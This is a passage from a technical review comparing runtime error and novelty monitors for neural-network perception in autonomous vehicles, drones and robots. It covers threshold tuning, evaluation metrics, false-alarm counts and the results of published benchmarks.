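The house numbers were by far the hardest collection for ODIN but among the easiest for SNGP, so a designer can't simply tune the threshold on whichever novel images seem most difficult. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also set the thresholds using CIFAR-100 as the example of novel data. ODIN then missed only 17 percent of the house numbers, but its false alarm rate rose from 5 to 20 percent. CIFAR-100 images resemble CIFAR-10 images, so catching them takes a strict threshold. A threshold tuned on an easier collection could be too loose and miss novel images that resemble CIFAR-10.

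Choosing features has the same problem. Li and colleagues found that the features that best distinguished one novel collection from ImageNet made other novel collections harder to detect.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested threshold tuning on 24 combinations of data, network and monitor, each against nine threats spanning new classes, distortions and attacks. They tuned each threshold on familiar images alone, then added examples of the tested threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. Thresholds worked best when only the tested threat was added. Adding the other eight made them worse, and once those eight were included, examples of the tested threat no longer helped. If the threat is unknown, they recommend tuning on familiar images alone, including those the network gets wrong.

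They suggest that a mixture of unrelated threats spreads the scores too widely. The mixture contains strange images that the network gets right and ordinary-looking ones that it gets wrong, and neither group provides much information about the next threat.

The threshold also depends on which score the designer maximises. In 116 of the first 864 experiments by Dang and colleagues, the threshold with the best F1 score rejected every output. If 80 percent of the tuning outputs are wrong, rejecting every output gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.89. They got better results from the g-mean, the square root of the product of error recall and the share of correct outputs accepted. It is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. The g-mean gives the two rates equal weight, which may not suit a system with few errors and many correct outputs.

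### AUROC and other summary scores

Researchers usually compare monitors with metrics that don't require choosing a threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots error recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that the monitor scores a random wrong output higher than a random correct one, or a random novel image higher than a random familiar one. Several comparisons above used this probability.

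Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose monitor A ranks 80 percent of errors above every correct output and the other 20 percent below every correct output. Monitor B ranks all errors above 80 percent of the correct outputs but below the remaining 20 percent. Both have an AUROC of 0.8. Monitor A can catch 80 percent of errors without a false alarm, while monitor B has to reject a fifth of all correct outputs before it catches any errors.

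A detector with a respectable AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be usable. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) tested simple nearest-neighbour detectors that look for unusual events in surveillance video. When the reference images came from the same collection as the test video, the average AUROC was 0.70. At ten frames per second, catching 90 percent of the unusual frames then meant about 26,400 false alarms an hour, compared with 32,400 for random guessing. With reference images from another collection, AUROC fell to 0.50, so these detectors would need new reference images for each camera.

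AUROC also does not account for the network's accuracy, as Jaeger and colleagues point out. Suppose a network makes 100 errors and its monitor has an AUROC of 0.85. If a change to the network adds 100 errors that the monitor ranks above every correct output, AUROC rises to 0.925, even though the network is less accurate and the system is no better at stopping the original errors.

Another common score is the false positive rate at 95 percent recall, or FPR95. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers use this name for two quantities. If novel images count as positive, FPR95 is the share of familiar images rejected when the detector catches 95 percent of the novel ones. If familiar images count as positive, it is the share of novel images accepted when the detector accepts 95 percent of the familiar ones. The comparisons of density and distance detectors above use the second definition.

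If FPR95 is computed with novel images as the positive class, the threshold changes with every novel collection in the test, which cannot happen in a deployed monitor. Treating familiar images as positive fixes the threshold, but accepting 95 percent of them means up to 1,800 false alarms an hour at ten frames per second. FPR95 does not measure how many novel images the detector would miss at a false alarm rate low enough for use in a car.

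An accuracy-rejection curve shows how the accuracy of the accepted outputs changes as the monitor rejects a larger share of outputs. A risk-coverage curve presents the same information by plotting the error rate of the accepted outputs against the share accepted. Both curves can look good mainly because the network is accurate, and neither directly shows how many of the rejected outputs were correct. Both also depend on the share of difficult images in the test set.

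Jaeger and colleagues recommended the area under the risk-coverage curve because it reflects both the network's accuracy and the monitor's ranking. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), including several of the same authors, found in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this area gives too much weight to errors with very high confidence. If one of 1,000 outputs is an error, moving it from the middle of the ranking to the most trusted position makes the area almost eleven times as large. Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all outputs, including rejected ones, so the same move only doubles the area. This change altered the ranking of methods on five of six data sets.

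### One hour of video

Counts for a fixed threshold are easier to judge than these averages. An hour of video at ten frames per second has 36,000 frames. If the network gives one output per frame and 1 percent are wrong, there are 360 errors and 35,640 correct outputs. With an error recall of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 3 percent, the monitor catches 270 errors, misses 90 and raises about 1,070 false alarms. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured these two rates for a robustness check on handwritten digits, so the rates may be optimistic for a road.

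The accuracy of the accepted outputs rises from 99 to 99.7 percent, but the monitor raises a false alarm every 3.4 seconds on average, and only one alarm in five flags a real error. The proportion of alarms that are correct depends strongly on how often the network is wrong, even if the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

| Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Justified alarms |
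|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27 | 9 | 1,079 | 2% |
| 1% | 270 | 90 | 1,069 | 20% |
| 10% | 2,700 | 900 | 972 | 74% |

A benchmark in which half the images are novel is closer to the last row than to the first. The more accurate the network, the lower the false alarm rate has to be for an alarm to be good evidence of an error.

Suppose a stricter threshold raises error recall to 90 percent and the false alarm rate to 15 percent. The g-mean rises from 0.85 to 0.87, so a designer who maximises it would choose the stricter threshold. In the hour of video, the monitor would catch 54 more errors but raise about 4,280 more false alarms, or 79 for each extra error caught.

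To raise only one false alarm an hour, the monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 0.003 percent. Showing a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 107,000 independent correct outputs, even if the monitor raised no false alarms in testing.

### Frames that resemble each other

These counts treat each frame as a separate event, but successive frames show nearly the same scene. The 90 missed errors could be 90 isolated frames or a single pedestrian whom the network fails to detect for nine seconds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a system that can ignore isolated misses but loses track of a stopped car ahead after the detector misses it nine times in a row. Five further misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, those 14 misses take 1.4 seconds.

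If each frame had an independent 0.25 percent chance of an undetected error, 14 such errors in a row would practically never happen. In traffic, a cause of error such as low sun can last several seconds, so the monitor may fail on every frame in that period.

False alarms can come in groups. The 1,070 false alarms could be more than a thousand brief interruptions or about 36 interruptions of three seconds each. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a robot controller, therefore counts how often a warning starts in each run and how long it lasts. A designer might trigger the fallback only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce false triggers to about one an hour. The real reduction will be smaller, because a shadow that causes one false alarm probably causes the next two. Waiting for the third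 alarm also delays the response by 0.2 seconds.

An hour of video also contains much less evidence than 36,000 independent images. If 50 successive frames provide about as much information as one, the hour contains the equivalent of only 720 independent images. The 95 percent confidence interval around a measured false alarm rate of 3 percent then runs from about 1.8 to 4.2 percent, instead of 2.8 to 3.2. *Early Warning Signals* recommends computing such intervals by resampling whole runs instead of single steps. The designer should also keep images of the same place together when dividing the data. Dario and colleagues put all images of each runway in the same set, because a random split would have placed near-copies of the training images in the validation set.

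### From rejected frames to accidents

Error recall weights all errors equally, but missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less dangerous than missing one in the road. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that account for the consequences of errors. They use two scores for what follows each output, one for safety and one for progress on the system's task, averaged over the test.

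- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score with perfect perception minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the progress score without the monitor minus the score with it.

In the simplest version, an accepted error scores 0 for safety, a rejected correct output scores 0 for progress, and everything else scores 1. For the hour of video, the safety gain is 270/36,000 = 0.0075, the residual hazard is 90/36,000 = 0.0025, and the availability cost is 1,069/36,000 = 0.03. Dividing the safety gain by the share of wrong outputs gives the error recall, and dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false alarm rate. The measures add information beyond these two rates only when the scores describe what happens to the whole system.

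Guerin and colleagues demonstrated this in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and the car has to detect them and brake. They ran the scene 53 times with various image faults, such as smoke and sun flare. The monitor checked each image's contrast and whether the detected objects were consistent from frame to frame. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

| What the scores describe | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
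|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the frames with errors and rejected about 9 percent of the correct ones. However, it prevented only half of the accidents, which occurred in 15 percent of the runs without it, and it cut driving time by 80 percent. Driving time fell so much because one false alarm ended the run. If the rejections of correct frames were spread evenly, the first would come after about 12 of the 220 frames. The safety result is rough because there were only about eight accidents in total. The simulation also let the car stop instantly, so it did not include the danger of braking suddenly in traffic.

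False alarms can also directly reduce safety. In a test of emergency landing for drones, Guerin and colleagues found that the safety gain was 0.805 when they counted the unsafe landing zones the monitor rejected, but only 0.108 when they scored where the drone finally landed. If the monitor rejected a good zone, the remaining options could be worse.

Salvi and colleagues applied the same measures to driving photographs and included a monitor that raises alarms at random. It is a useful baseline because a monitor that rejects half of all outputs at random also catches half of the errors. When they counted only missed cars that could lead to a collision, the random monitor had an availability cost of 0.43. Their own monitor had an availability cost of 0.03, but its safety gain was zero, so it prevented none of these errors. Small differences in their results are unreliable, because safety gain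 and residual hazard should add to the same total for every monitor of the same network, but across all missed objects the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

The best threshold therefore depends on the fallback as well as the monitor. The hour of video has about four false alarms for every error caught, so the monitor is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one error outweighs the harm of four unnecessary fallbacks. *RESCUE* (2026) set thresholds for robot monitors by minimising the total cost of intervening. For five of eight combinations of monitor and fallback, the chosen threshold raised no alarms on new data. Replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery reduced the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, so improving the fallback may help more than improving the monitor.

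## What the benchmark comparisons found

No monitor performs best in all the published comparisons, which differ in their networks, test images and scoring targets. Most of the main studies date from before 2025, so newer monitors may outperform the best ones described here. The reasons the studies' results differ still apply to newer tests.

### Novel images

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compared three monitors on a small network with about 100,000 parameters. One monitor reconstructs each input and rejects those it reconstructs badly. The others are ODIN and the yes/no box monitor by Henzinger and colleagues. The 79 test sets mixed German traffic signs or CIFAR-10 photographs with unfamiliar images showing new classes, sensor faults, weather effects or adversarial attacks. The researchers tuned every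 monitor on familiar images only, because a designer will not know which unfamiliar ones to expect.

Ferreira and colleagues scored the monitors' verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and around 0 if the verdicts are random. With new classes, the coefficients ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. The reconstruction monitor reached 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. No monitor was significantly better than the others over all the test sets, and Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

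The false alarm rates in this benchmark are hard to interpret. The snow and fog tests drew their familiar images from the same collection, so a monitor should reject a similar share of them in both. Yet the reconstruction monitor's false alarm rate on traffic signs is 0 percent in the snow test and 93 percent in the fog test, while its miss rate is 29 percent in both. Some tables may have swapped the false alarm and miss rates. In a test on familiar images alone, which avoids this problem, the coefficient between the network's labels and the true labels was 0.96 for traffic signs without a monitor. Adding any of the three monitors lowered it to between 0.50 and 0.64, so all three must have rejected many correct outputs.

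In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and compared ODIN with softmax confidence and OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class to the output using distances from the training data. The novel images were small ImageNet photographs, house numbers and random noise. Larger networks gave better results. ODIN had the highest AUROC in six of the twelve combinations of network and novel image set, softmax confidence in five, and OpenMax in one. With thresholds that caught 95 percent of the novel images, softmax confidence raised the fewest false alarms in eight of the twelve combinations, but it still rejected between 13 and 60 percent of the familiar images when the novel ones were photographs or house numbers.

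In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) tested 19 monitors on a small digit-recognition network with twelve kinds of unfamiliar images. A Mahalanobis detector had the highest or joint-highest AUROC on seven kinds, including clothing, house numbers and Japanese characters. GradNorm was best on the other five, including blurred digits, rotated digits and an adversarial attack. But GradNorm's AUROC was 0 percent on digits with inverted colours, so it ranked nearly every inverted digit as more familiar than the normal ones.

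This ranking is fragile. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 100 percent when computed on a GPU and 46 percent on a CPU. Azeem and colleagues traced the difference to rounding errors of about a millionth, which a standard routine for the covariance matrix magnified. This can happen if some neurons hardly vary on the training images, because the Mahalanobis distance divides by their variance.

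Several of the 19 scores also seem to have the wrong sign. The energy score is always close to the highest logit, so the two should perform similarly as monitors. Instead, their AUROCs add up to about 100 percent on all twelve kinds of images. On the adversarial attack, for example, the energy score got 94 percent and the highest logit 6 percent. The Gaussian interval monitor's results are similarly contradictory. Its AUROC on inverted digits is 0 percent, but in a separate test it detected all of them while rejecting 29 percent of ordinary digits.

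Shared test data and code can prevent some of these problems. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) reports results for nearly 40 methods on the 1,000-class ImageNet. It also applies a "full-spectrum" test from earlier work, in which a detector has to reject new classes but accept altered pictures of known ones. A detector that responds to any change in lighting can do well in a standard novelty test and badly in this one. The full-spectrum test doesn't measure error detection, because a perfect detector would accept every altered picture of a known class, including those the classifier mislabels.

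Newer results have changed which methods perform best, but new classes that resemble the known ones are still hard to detect. In the 2026 OpenOOD results by Yahiaoui and colleagues, scored boxes were usually best on images clearly different from the known classes, but rarely on similar ones. Their results on the clearly different images were a large improvement on those of the yes/no boxes of 2021. Normalizing features has also improved the Mahalanobis distance, though it still misses many novel images.

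### Errors on familiar and altered images

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, scored monitors by the errors they stopped. They compared softmax scores from an ordinary network with Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of up to 50 networks, and Flipout, a Bayesian method that treats the weights as random. They tested all four on digits, CIFAR-10 and European traffic signs, but only softmax and dropout on ImageNet. They set the thresholds on familiar validation images, aiming for false alarm rates of about 1, 5 and 10 percent.

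No monitor lowered the accuracy of the accepted outputs, and most raised it considerably. On distorted digits, the ordinary network was right 76 percent of the time, while most monitors at the 10 percent setting raised the accuracy of accepted outputs above 95 percent. On undistorted digits, a threshold on the softmax output alone raised accuracy from 97 to almost 100 percent while accepting about 88 percent of the images. Flipout was difficult to use because training on traffic signs sometimes failed to produce a working network.

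Weiss and Tonella also proposed a combined score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy on accepted outputs and the share of outputs accepted. For the undistorted digits, this score is about 0.94 with the softmax monitor and 0.98 without any monitor. A designer who maximized this score with equal weights would therefore remove a monitor that stops nearly every error. The formula allows other weights, and a safety-critical system would need to weight accuracy much more heavily.

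Jaeger and colleagues ranked confidence scores on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue samples. Some rankings almost reversed between familiar images and new classes. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the highest logit ranked twelfth at finding errors on familiar photographs but first or second on three collections of new classes. Softmax confidence averaged over dropout runs ranked second on familiar photographs, but seventh on new classes from CIFAR-100 and tenth on new classes from small ImageNet photographs.

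### Object detectors

An object detector may find dozens of objects in one image, so a monitor can't look up the store for a single predicted class. A pedestrian may also fill only a small part of the image, in which case most of the neuron values reflect the rest of the street. Hashemi and colleagues therefore used one set of Gaussian intervals for all images. Their monitor counts the neurons whose values fall outside their intervals and compares this count with those of 100 calibration images. It rejects an image if at most about 5 percent of the calibration images had a count at least as high.

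One study tested the monitor on a detector for street scenes. The monitor rejected 3 of 100 familiar images when it watched the last hidden layer and 6 of 100 when it watched the layer before it. It rejected all 200 images from two other driving datasets and at least 91 of every 100 images with moderate or strong Gaussian noise. With weak noise, it rejected only 7 to 9 of 100 images, although this noise already made the detector miss many objects.

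The study compared two layers but did not compare its monitor with others. It didn't measure how well the detector worked on the two other driving datasets, one of which shows a German city much like the familiar scenes. If the detector was right on those images, every alarm on them would be false by the OMS standard.

A 2026 experiment by Dario and colleagues scored monitors against the detector's errors. It used 2,212 synthetic landing images of runways that the detector had not seen in training. The detector was counted as wrong if it missed the runway, reported a false one or placed its box too inaccurately. It made such an error on about 20 percent of the images. The table shows error recall, false alarm rate and the share of rejections that were justified, all calculated from the published safety gain and availability cost.

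| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Rejected images that had an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions (position and attitude) | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties (OOD) | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Boxes on internal values (OMS) | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The first two monitors were barely better than a random monitor, for which the detector would be wrong in about 20 percent of the rejected images. The box monitor was clearly better, though it still missed four out of five errors. These rates slightly understate the usefulness of the operating-conditions monitor, because it rejects images from outside the permitted approach, where the system should not rely on the detector even when it is right.

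The three monitors overlapped a little more than they would by chance. Together they caught 48 percent of the errors, while three independent monitors with the same error recalls would catch about 51 percent. Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because their combined gain nearly equals the sum of their separate gains. But the gains of monitors that reject images at random also nearly add up, and so do their false alarms.

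The results changed when the researchers altered the images. With medium or strong defocus blur, the OOD monitor caught every error because it rejected every image, including the 58 percent of medium-blur images that the detector had processed correctly. With strong noise, the box monitor caught only 6 percent of the errors while rejecting 46 percent of the correct outputs, so random rejection would have worked better. This is probably because the box monitor checks internal values only for the boxes that the detector reports, and the detector may not report any if noise hides the runway completely.

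### Predicting when a car will leave the track

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether monitors can warn of driving failures. In the simulator, a small network steers a car directly from camera images. The recorded drives contained 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some occurred in rain, fog, snow or darkness, and others occurred in sunshine because the researchers who made the recordings had used deliberately faulty networks.

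The study compared ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with two earlier monitors. SelfOracle reconstructs the camera image, and ThirdEye analyses maps of the image areas that influence the network's output. Each monitor had to raise an alarm within a set one-second window, one to three seconds before the failure. The table gives averages over these times and all conditions. Grewal and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using one-second windows from normal sunny drives, and these thresholds determine the expected false alarms.

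| Monitor | Failures predicted | Justified alarms | Expected false alarms per hour | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 4 | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 4 | 2.5 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 36 | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 36 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 180 | Far slower than the others |

The thresholds differ because the study reports each monitor at the best of five settings. Choosing the settings from the test results probably overstates every monitor's performance, but it doesn't explain why the ensembles did best, since their thresholds allowed the fewest false alarms. The ensemble of 50 predicted every failure one second ahead and 84 percent of failures three seconds ahead. Earlier work in the same simulator suggests that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at the simulated speed of 30 miles per hour.

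How well the monitors predicted failures depended heavily on the cause. SelfOracle predicted 95 percent of failures in extreme weather but only 57 percent of those caused by faulty networks. This fits its design, because it uses only the image, and the images in the faulty-network tests show ordinary sunny roads. An ensemble of ten predicted 95 percent of the faulty-network failures. In extreme weather, SelfOracle had fewer false alarms than the ensembles of five and ten. About 72 percent of its alarms were justified, compared with 42 percent of theirs.

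The ensembles' success with faulty networks may be misleading. Their members were newly trained, reliable networks, not the faulty ones that had driven the car in the recordings. The members may therefore have disagreed because the car was drifting towards the edge of the track, which produces unusual views. Such a warning would still be useful, but it would not show that a faulty network's own uncertainty reveals its faults.

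### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What it compared | Target | Best monitor | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Reconstruction, boxes and ODIN on one small network design | New classes and altered images | None significantly better | Published rates inconsistent |
| Henriksson and colleagues | Softmax, ODIN and OpenMax on four CIFAR-10 networks | Novel images | Softmax and ODIN about equal | 13–60% for softmax on real images, catching 95% of novel ones |
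| Weiss and Tonella | Softmax, dropout, ensembles and Flipout on four collections | Wrong outputs | All helped, and softmax was enough on digits | Set to about 1, 5 or 10% |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Softmax, logit, dropout and specially trained scores on six collections | Wrong outputs, including those on new classes | Softmax overall, highest logit for new classes on CIFAR-10 | No fixed threshold |
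| *OpenOOD v1.5* | Nearly 40 detectors on ImageNet | New classes | Varies with the data in the 2026 results | 68% for scored boxes in 2026, catching 95% of similar novel images |
| Azeem and colleagues | 19 monitors on a digit network | Twelve kinds of unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis on seven, GradNorm on five | No fixed threshold |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Intervals at two layers of an object detector | Unfamiliar images | No rival tested | 3–6% |
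| Grewal and colleagues | Ensembles, dropout, SelfOracle and ThirdEye in a driving simulator | Leaving the track within three seconds | Ensemble of 50 | Set to 0.1% of normal one-second windows |
| Dario and colleagues | Operating limits, image properties and boxes on a runway detector | Images with a detection error | Boxes on unaltered images | 8% |

The false alarm rates would all be too high for a car that brakes at every alarm. The lowest, in the driving simulator, is a target for calm and sunny conditions. At that rate, the car would still stop unnecessarily about four times an hour.

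### Why the winners differ

A monitor's AUROC depends partly on the network under test. Henriksson and colleagues saved a copy of each network after every ten passes through the training data and tested the monitors on all the copies. On small ImageNet photographs, AUROC rose almost in line with the network's accuracy. But copies whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point differed in AUROC by up to 10 points on these photographs and 20 points on house numbers.

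These differences are larger than the gaps between the monitors. With the most accurate copy of each network, the best and worst monitors were at most 5.3 points apart on any collection of real images. A comparison that uses only one copy of a network could therefore easily have a different winner after retraining. Softmax confidence varied in the same way even though it has no settings to tune, so bad tuning can't be the only explanation.

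With the VGG-16 network, all three monitors rated random noise as more familiar than real photographs, with AUROCs below 35 percent. According to Henriksson and colleagues, noise produced stronger responses inside this network than the training images did. Less accurate copies of the same network did not have this problem, which suggests that overfitting contributed to it. The network in the 2021 benchmark instead had low accuracy. Its coefficient of 0.74 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 77 percent, so the near-random results there may be due as much to the network as to the monitors.

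The data used for tuning can also determine which method performs best. Henriksson and colleagues tried 168 settings for ODIN and 50 for OpenMax on each network, and kept those with the best average AUROC on novel images. Even with this tuning, ODIN only matched softmax confidence. The 2021 benchmark allowed no tuning on novel images.

Azeem and colleagues show how the choice of tuning images affects later results. When they tuned four monitors to detect CIFAR-10 photographs, the Gaussian interval monitor detected 99 percent of them and the energy score only 17 percent. But the Gaussian monitor also rejected 29 percent of ordinary digits, compared with 3 percent for the energy score, so their detection rates are not directly comparable. The box monitor ended up with a useless setting that rejected 9 percent of both ordinary and noisy digits and none of the photographs. When they tuned the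 monitors on Japanese characters instead, the energy score overtook the Gaussian monitor on noisy, blurred and rotated digits.

The evidence on which layer to monitor is weaker. In the street-scene test by Hashemi and colleagues, monitoring the last hidden layer detected 65 of 100 images with a weak adversarial attack, and monitoring the layer before it detected 61. That difference is too small to show which layer is better. On a different task, Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor for missed objects in lidar scans that worked better with earlier layers than with the final one. Early layers may retain information about small or distant objects that later layers discard, but a designer would have to test this on their own detector.

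The choice of score can hide large differences between monitors. Grewal and colleagues rank monitors by the F3 score, which gives recall much more weight than precision. Dropout with 32 runs scored 76 percent and SelfOracle 75 percent, but 63 percent of dropout's alarms were false, compared with 40 percent of SelfOracle's. Dropout predicts more failures, so a team might prefer it if the system can hand over to a safe and gentle fallback, but might not if the only fallback is emergency braking.

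A monitor's performance also depends on the kind of unfamiliar input, as the results for SelfOracle and GradNorm show. A monitor can only react to changes that affect what it measures. Image brightness reveals nothing about a faulty network on a sunny road, and internal values may reveal little about a runway that the detector has missed entirely. Average performance across many kinds of input therefore depends on which kinds the researchers included.

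### How often softmax confidence is enough

Softmax confidence did about as well as more elaborate monitors in several of these tests, especially at finding errors on familiar images. Jaeger and colleagues named it the best method overall. For convolutional networks, they ranked plain softmax confidence between third and ninth at finding these errors, depending on the dataset, and between first and fourth when it was averaged over dropout runs. Much of the benefit of an uncertainty monitor may therefore come from better softmax values rather than from a new way of measuring disagreement.

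Its results on novel images were more mixed. In tests by Henriksson and colleagues, the choice of monitor hardly affected how many outputs the system could use. They mixed equal numbers of familiar and novel images and allowed 10 percent of the accepted outputs to be wrong. When the novel images were photographs or house numbers, softmax confidence could accept 48 to 55 percent of all images, ODIN 47 to 55 percent, and OpenMax 47 to 54 percent.

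On the digit network tested by Azeem and colleagues, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 68 percent over the twelve kinds of images, which ranks it fourth of 19 in the published results. If the seven scores that average 40 percent or lower do have the wrong sign, correcting them moves it down to eighth, still within ten percentage points of the leader. But a well-chosen distance detector would have been clearly better at recognising photographs or house numbers.

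Some tasks don't allow a direct comparison with softmax confidence. A network that outputs a steering angle has no softmax layer, so Grewal and colleagues could not include that comparison. An object detector does give each box a confidence score. The runway detector already discarded boxes that scored below 0.695, so the monitors in that experiment had to find the errors that remained. A confidence threshold can remove a doubtful box, but it can't catch a missed object, because there is no box to score.

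### No formal robustness check

None of the nine comparisons includes a robustness check that proves a minimum radius for each input. In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues cite the check by Liu, Chen and colleagues as an example of an input monitor but test the reconstruction monitor instead. Schotschneider and colleagues list the same check in their survey but don't compare its results with those of other monitors.

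The omission is partly due to what these benchmarks usually target. Azeem and colleagues argue that a robustness proof can cover noise or rain, but not an elephant shown to a traffic-sign network. They also consider verification too computationally demanding for practical networks. That is true of complete verification, but their own digit networks were small enough for some formal methods. A Lipschitz test takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on small networks trained for it. The three monitors in the 2021 benchmark took 25 to 222 milliseconds, although on different hardware.

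Of the methods compared, ODIN is the closest to a robustness check. It changes each image slightly, using the network's gradient, and then measures the softmax confidence. This shows how the network responds to one particular change, but ODIN doesn't search for a change that would alter the predicted class or prove that none exists. Weiss and Tonella include the gap between the two highest softmax values, which is closely related to the logit margin used in a Lipschitz test. Monte Carlo dropout changes the network instead of the image.

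Two other methods in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues come close. One transforms the input and rejects it if the softmax output changes too much, but it is meant to detect adversarial attacks. The other combines several monitors for traffic signs, including one for robustness, so its overall result doesn't show what the robustness monitor contributes. Outside these benchmarks, Yan and Weng compared softmax confidence with radii estimated by an attack. The radii were slightly better at finding errors on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on ImageNet.

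Published results on digits allow a rough comparison between a formal check and a softmax monitor. At one threshold, the formal check by Liu and colleagues caught 89 percent of errors and rejected 8 percent of correct outputs. The softmax monitor tested by Weiss and Tonella caught nearly all errors and rejected about 9 percent of correct outputs, a figure calculated from the 88 percent of images it accepted. The networks differed, and the one with the softmax monitor was less accurate, so these results can't show which monitor is better. But they give no reason to expect a formal check to catch more ordinary errors than softmax confidence.

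The formal check rejected nearly all images from a strong single-step adversarial attack on digits, but it could hardly recognise such attacks on photographs. The three monitors in the 2021 benchmark were also close to random on this type of attack, with coefficients between −0.23 and 0.19 on photographs and traffic signs. On the digit network that Azeem and colleagues tested, softmax confidence already had an AUROC of 92 percent against a single-step attack.

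## Whether to combine the monitors or choose one

Most of these comparisons test monitors one at a time, but a system can run several at once. The main reason to combine monitors is that they miss different errors. A robustness check may accept a dog that the network confidently labels a truck, and a density-based detector may accept a familiar pickup that the network barely distinguishes from a car. A system that runs both has a chance of stopping both errors.

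Some engineers already combine monitors. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency landing system for drones that uses Monte Carlo dropout, a higher-resolution check of doubtful areas, and a hierarchy of classes. They also describe four monitors for a taxiing aircraft, which use several sensors, conventional image processing, and a network that reconstructs the camera image. They consider such combinations promising but write that finding the best one is still difficult.

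One reason to use a single monitor is that every added monitor can raise its own false alarms. Each added monitor also needs a threshold, test data and processing time, and after each retraining the team must retest both the added monitor and the combination. Ferreira and colleagues name simplicity as a key property of safety monitors because it helps engineers make them reliable.

Two monitors may also need incompatible network architectures. The verified Lipschitz certifier by Tobler and colleagues handles only a plain type of network, while the density-based detector DDU relies on residual connections. Monitors that do work on the same network can still fail together. If the network gives a dog the same features as a truck, the logit margin will be large and the feature density high, so neither score will raise an alarm.

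### Alarm on either or on both

The simplest ways to combine the monitors are to reject an output if either one raises an alarm, or to reject it only if both do. To compare these rules, suppose that 60 percent of a network's errors are on near-boundary inputs, 30 percent on novel inputs and 10 percent on inputs that are neither. The table shows how many of these errors each monitor catches, assuming that the two verdicts are independent within each row.

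| Outputs | Robustness check rejects | Density-based detector rejects | Either rejects | Both reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-boundary errors (60%) | 75% | 10% | 77.5% | 7.5% |
| Novel errors (30%) | 10% | 80% | 82% | 8% |
| Other errors (10%) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All errors | 48% | 30% | 71% | 7% |
| Correct outputs | 3% | 3% | 5.9% | 0.09% |

A near-boundary error gets past both monitors with probability 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, so the either rule catches 77.5 percent of these errors. It catches 1 − 0.90 × 0.20 = 82 percent of novel errors. Weighting the rows gives an overall catch rate of 0.6 × 77.5 + 0.3 × 82 = 71 percent. The false alarm rate is 1 − 0.97² = 5.9 percent.

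In an hour of video with 360 errors among 36,000 frames, the either rule would catch 256 errors, compared with 173 for the robustness check alone. It would also raise about 2,110 false alarms instead of 1,070. Each extra error caught comes with between 12 and 13 extra false alarms.

These results depend little on the assumption that the monitors are independent. Whatever their overlap, the either rule would catch between 69 and 78 percent of errors in this case, because each monitor mainly catches a different kind of error. The false alarm rate would be between 3 and 6 percent. The rule would still miss the 10 percent of errors that are neither near-boundary nor novel.

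Comparing 71 percent with 48 is unfair, though, because the combination rejects almost twice as many correct outputs. The fair comparison is with a single monitor whose threshold is loosened until it also has 5.9 percent false alarms. On the digit network that Liu, Chen and colleagues tested, a robustness check caught 75 percent of errors at 3 percent false alarms and 89 percent at 8 percent. Interpolating gives about 83 percent at 5.9 percent. If the loosened check also catches 17 percent of novel errors, its total recall is 55 percent. The combination still catches clearly more errors, because loosening a robustness check does little to catch errors on novel inputs.

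The result reverses if novel errors are rare. If they make up 2 percent of errors and near-boundary errors make up 88 percent, the either rule catches 70 percent of all errors and the loosened robustness check catches 73 percent. At these detection rates, adding the density-based detector is worthwhile only if more than about 7 percent of errors are on novel inputs. A designer therefore needs at least a rough idea of how common each kind of error will be before deciding whether to add a monitor.

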